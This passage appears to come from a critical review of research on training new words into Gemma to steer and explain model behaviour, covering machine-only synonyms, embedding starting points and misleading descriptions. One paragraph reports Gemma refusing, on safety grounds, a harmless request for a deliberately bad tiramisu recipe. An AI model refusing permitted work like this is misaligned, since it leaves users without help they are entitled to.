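The researchers tried "Give me a lack answer" on the unmodified model. Gemma's answers shortened from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a drop equal to 65% of the target effect. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and ended with "Repeat". The request also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from a median of 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the trained word.

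Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has the same effect on machines as the trained word but that people see as unrelated. The Gemini result is striking because it shows the effect doesn't depend on Gemma's new embedding. But the researchers relied on their own intuition to judge how people would understand the word. A person told to give "a lack answer" might also guess that they should leave things out, and a test with people could settle whether they do.

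An odd request might also shorten answers whatever word it contains. Other synonyms that Gemma gave for the single-sentence word partly test this. "Text" cut the average answer to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did, but "record" left it at 42.8, so odd nouns don't always shorten answers. Without results for randomly chosen nouns, it is hard to tell how unusual "lack" is.

Many of the other synonyms may reflect the starting point the researchers chose for each new word's embedding. They copied the embedding of an existing word that they considered neutral, using "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma later gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms for the word trained on short answers. It gave "solitary", "lone" and "single" for the word trained on frequent use of "like", and "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique" for the word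 trained on flattery.

These words fit the starting points much better than they fit most of the concepts. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer did make Gemma more flattering, reproducing 25% of the target effect, but Gemma may have suggested the word because it is close to "single". Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting word. A choice made before training seems to have influenced the explanation, as with the warm start of a natural language autoencoder.

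### A description that works but misleads

The description with the highest score, 127%, would mislead a human reader. The researchers created the training answers by asking for a "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect answer". Gemini's summary of Gemma's replies instead called for a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, without complete sentences or coherent explanations.

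Another model rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it fitted the concept of a wrong answer. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 1.3, the training answers 7.6, and the answers produced by this description 9.3. A random string can score well because it is not a correct answer. But a person who read the description would expect gibberish from the trained word and might not be prepared for a fluent, false answer.

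Changing the prompt changed the behaviour, so the test established a causal effect. But it couldn't show that the description and the trained word produce the same behaviour, because it measured only one property of the answers. Comparing the answers' length, fluency and subject matter as well would probably have revealed the difference.

Plug-in evaluation also judges a description by its effect on Gemma, so a description can pass even if a person would understand it differently. "Lack" did fairly well on the test, but it would give most people only a vague idea of the concept. Researchers could test whether a description helps people by asking them to use it to predict how the model will answer new questions.

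### Who chose the concepts

In most of these experiments, people had already put the concept into words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues created the training answers with instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". Five more concepts came from the AxBench benchmark and also had English descriptions, such as references to islands or to payments. Known concepts let researchers check the results, and the "wrong answer" description would have been much harder to question without the original instruction. But these experiments can't show that the method works for concepts that only machines have.

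Two experiments let a model's own judgements define the concept. In the earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them itself. They trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, then asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the word meant. Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2.

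When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. We can learn something about Gemma's preferences from this, but refusals might account for the whole difference in scores. If ordinary answers averaged 3.8 and refusals scored 1, about one refusal in every five answers would lower the average to 3.2. People had also supplied the idea of a good answer and the scale, so the word captures how Gemma applies a human concept.

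In the second experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained Gemma on a word that is closer to a machine concept. The word meant "likely" answers, defined as those to which Gemini assigns an average probability per byte at least about 3% higher than it assigns to a reference answer. They trained it jointly with words for "short" answers and for "numerical" answers, which contain more numbers. When asked for a likely answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt.

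However, the meaning of the new word for "likely" overlaps heavily with brevity. Asking for a short answer with the new word for "short" produced a likely answer 72% of the time, more often than asking for a likely one did. The researchers argue that "likely" doesn't simply mean "short" to Gemma, because when they asked for answers that were both likely and numerical, only 4% were short. That request produced likely answers 24% of the time, compared with 10% when they asked only for numerical ones. The word therefore seems to convey something besides brevity, but the effect is modest.

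People can define "likely" in one sentence, but the definition doesn't tell them what Gemini's more probable answers have in common. Gemma, which learned the word, may also have picked up part of that pattern, though it is a pattern in Gemini's answers rather than its own. The researchers' measurements of how well the word controlled Gemma's answers show that a model can use such a word before anyone has explained what it means.
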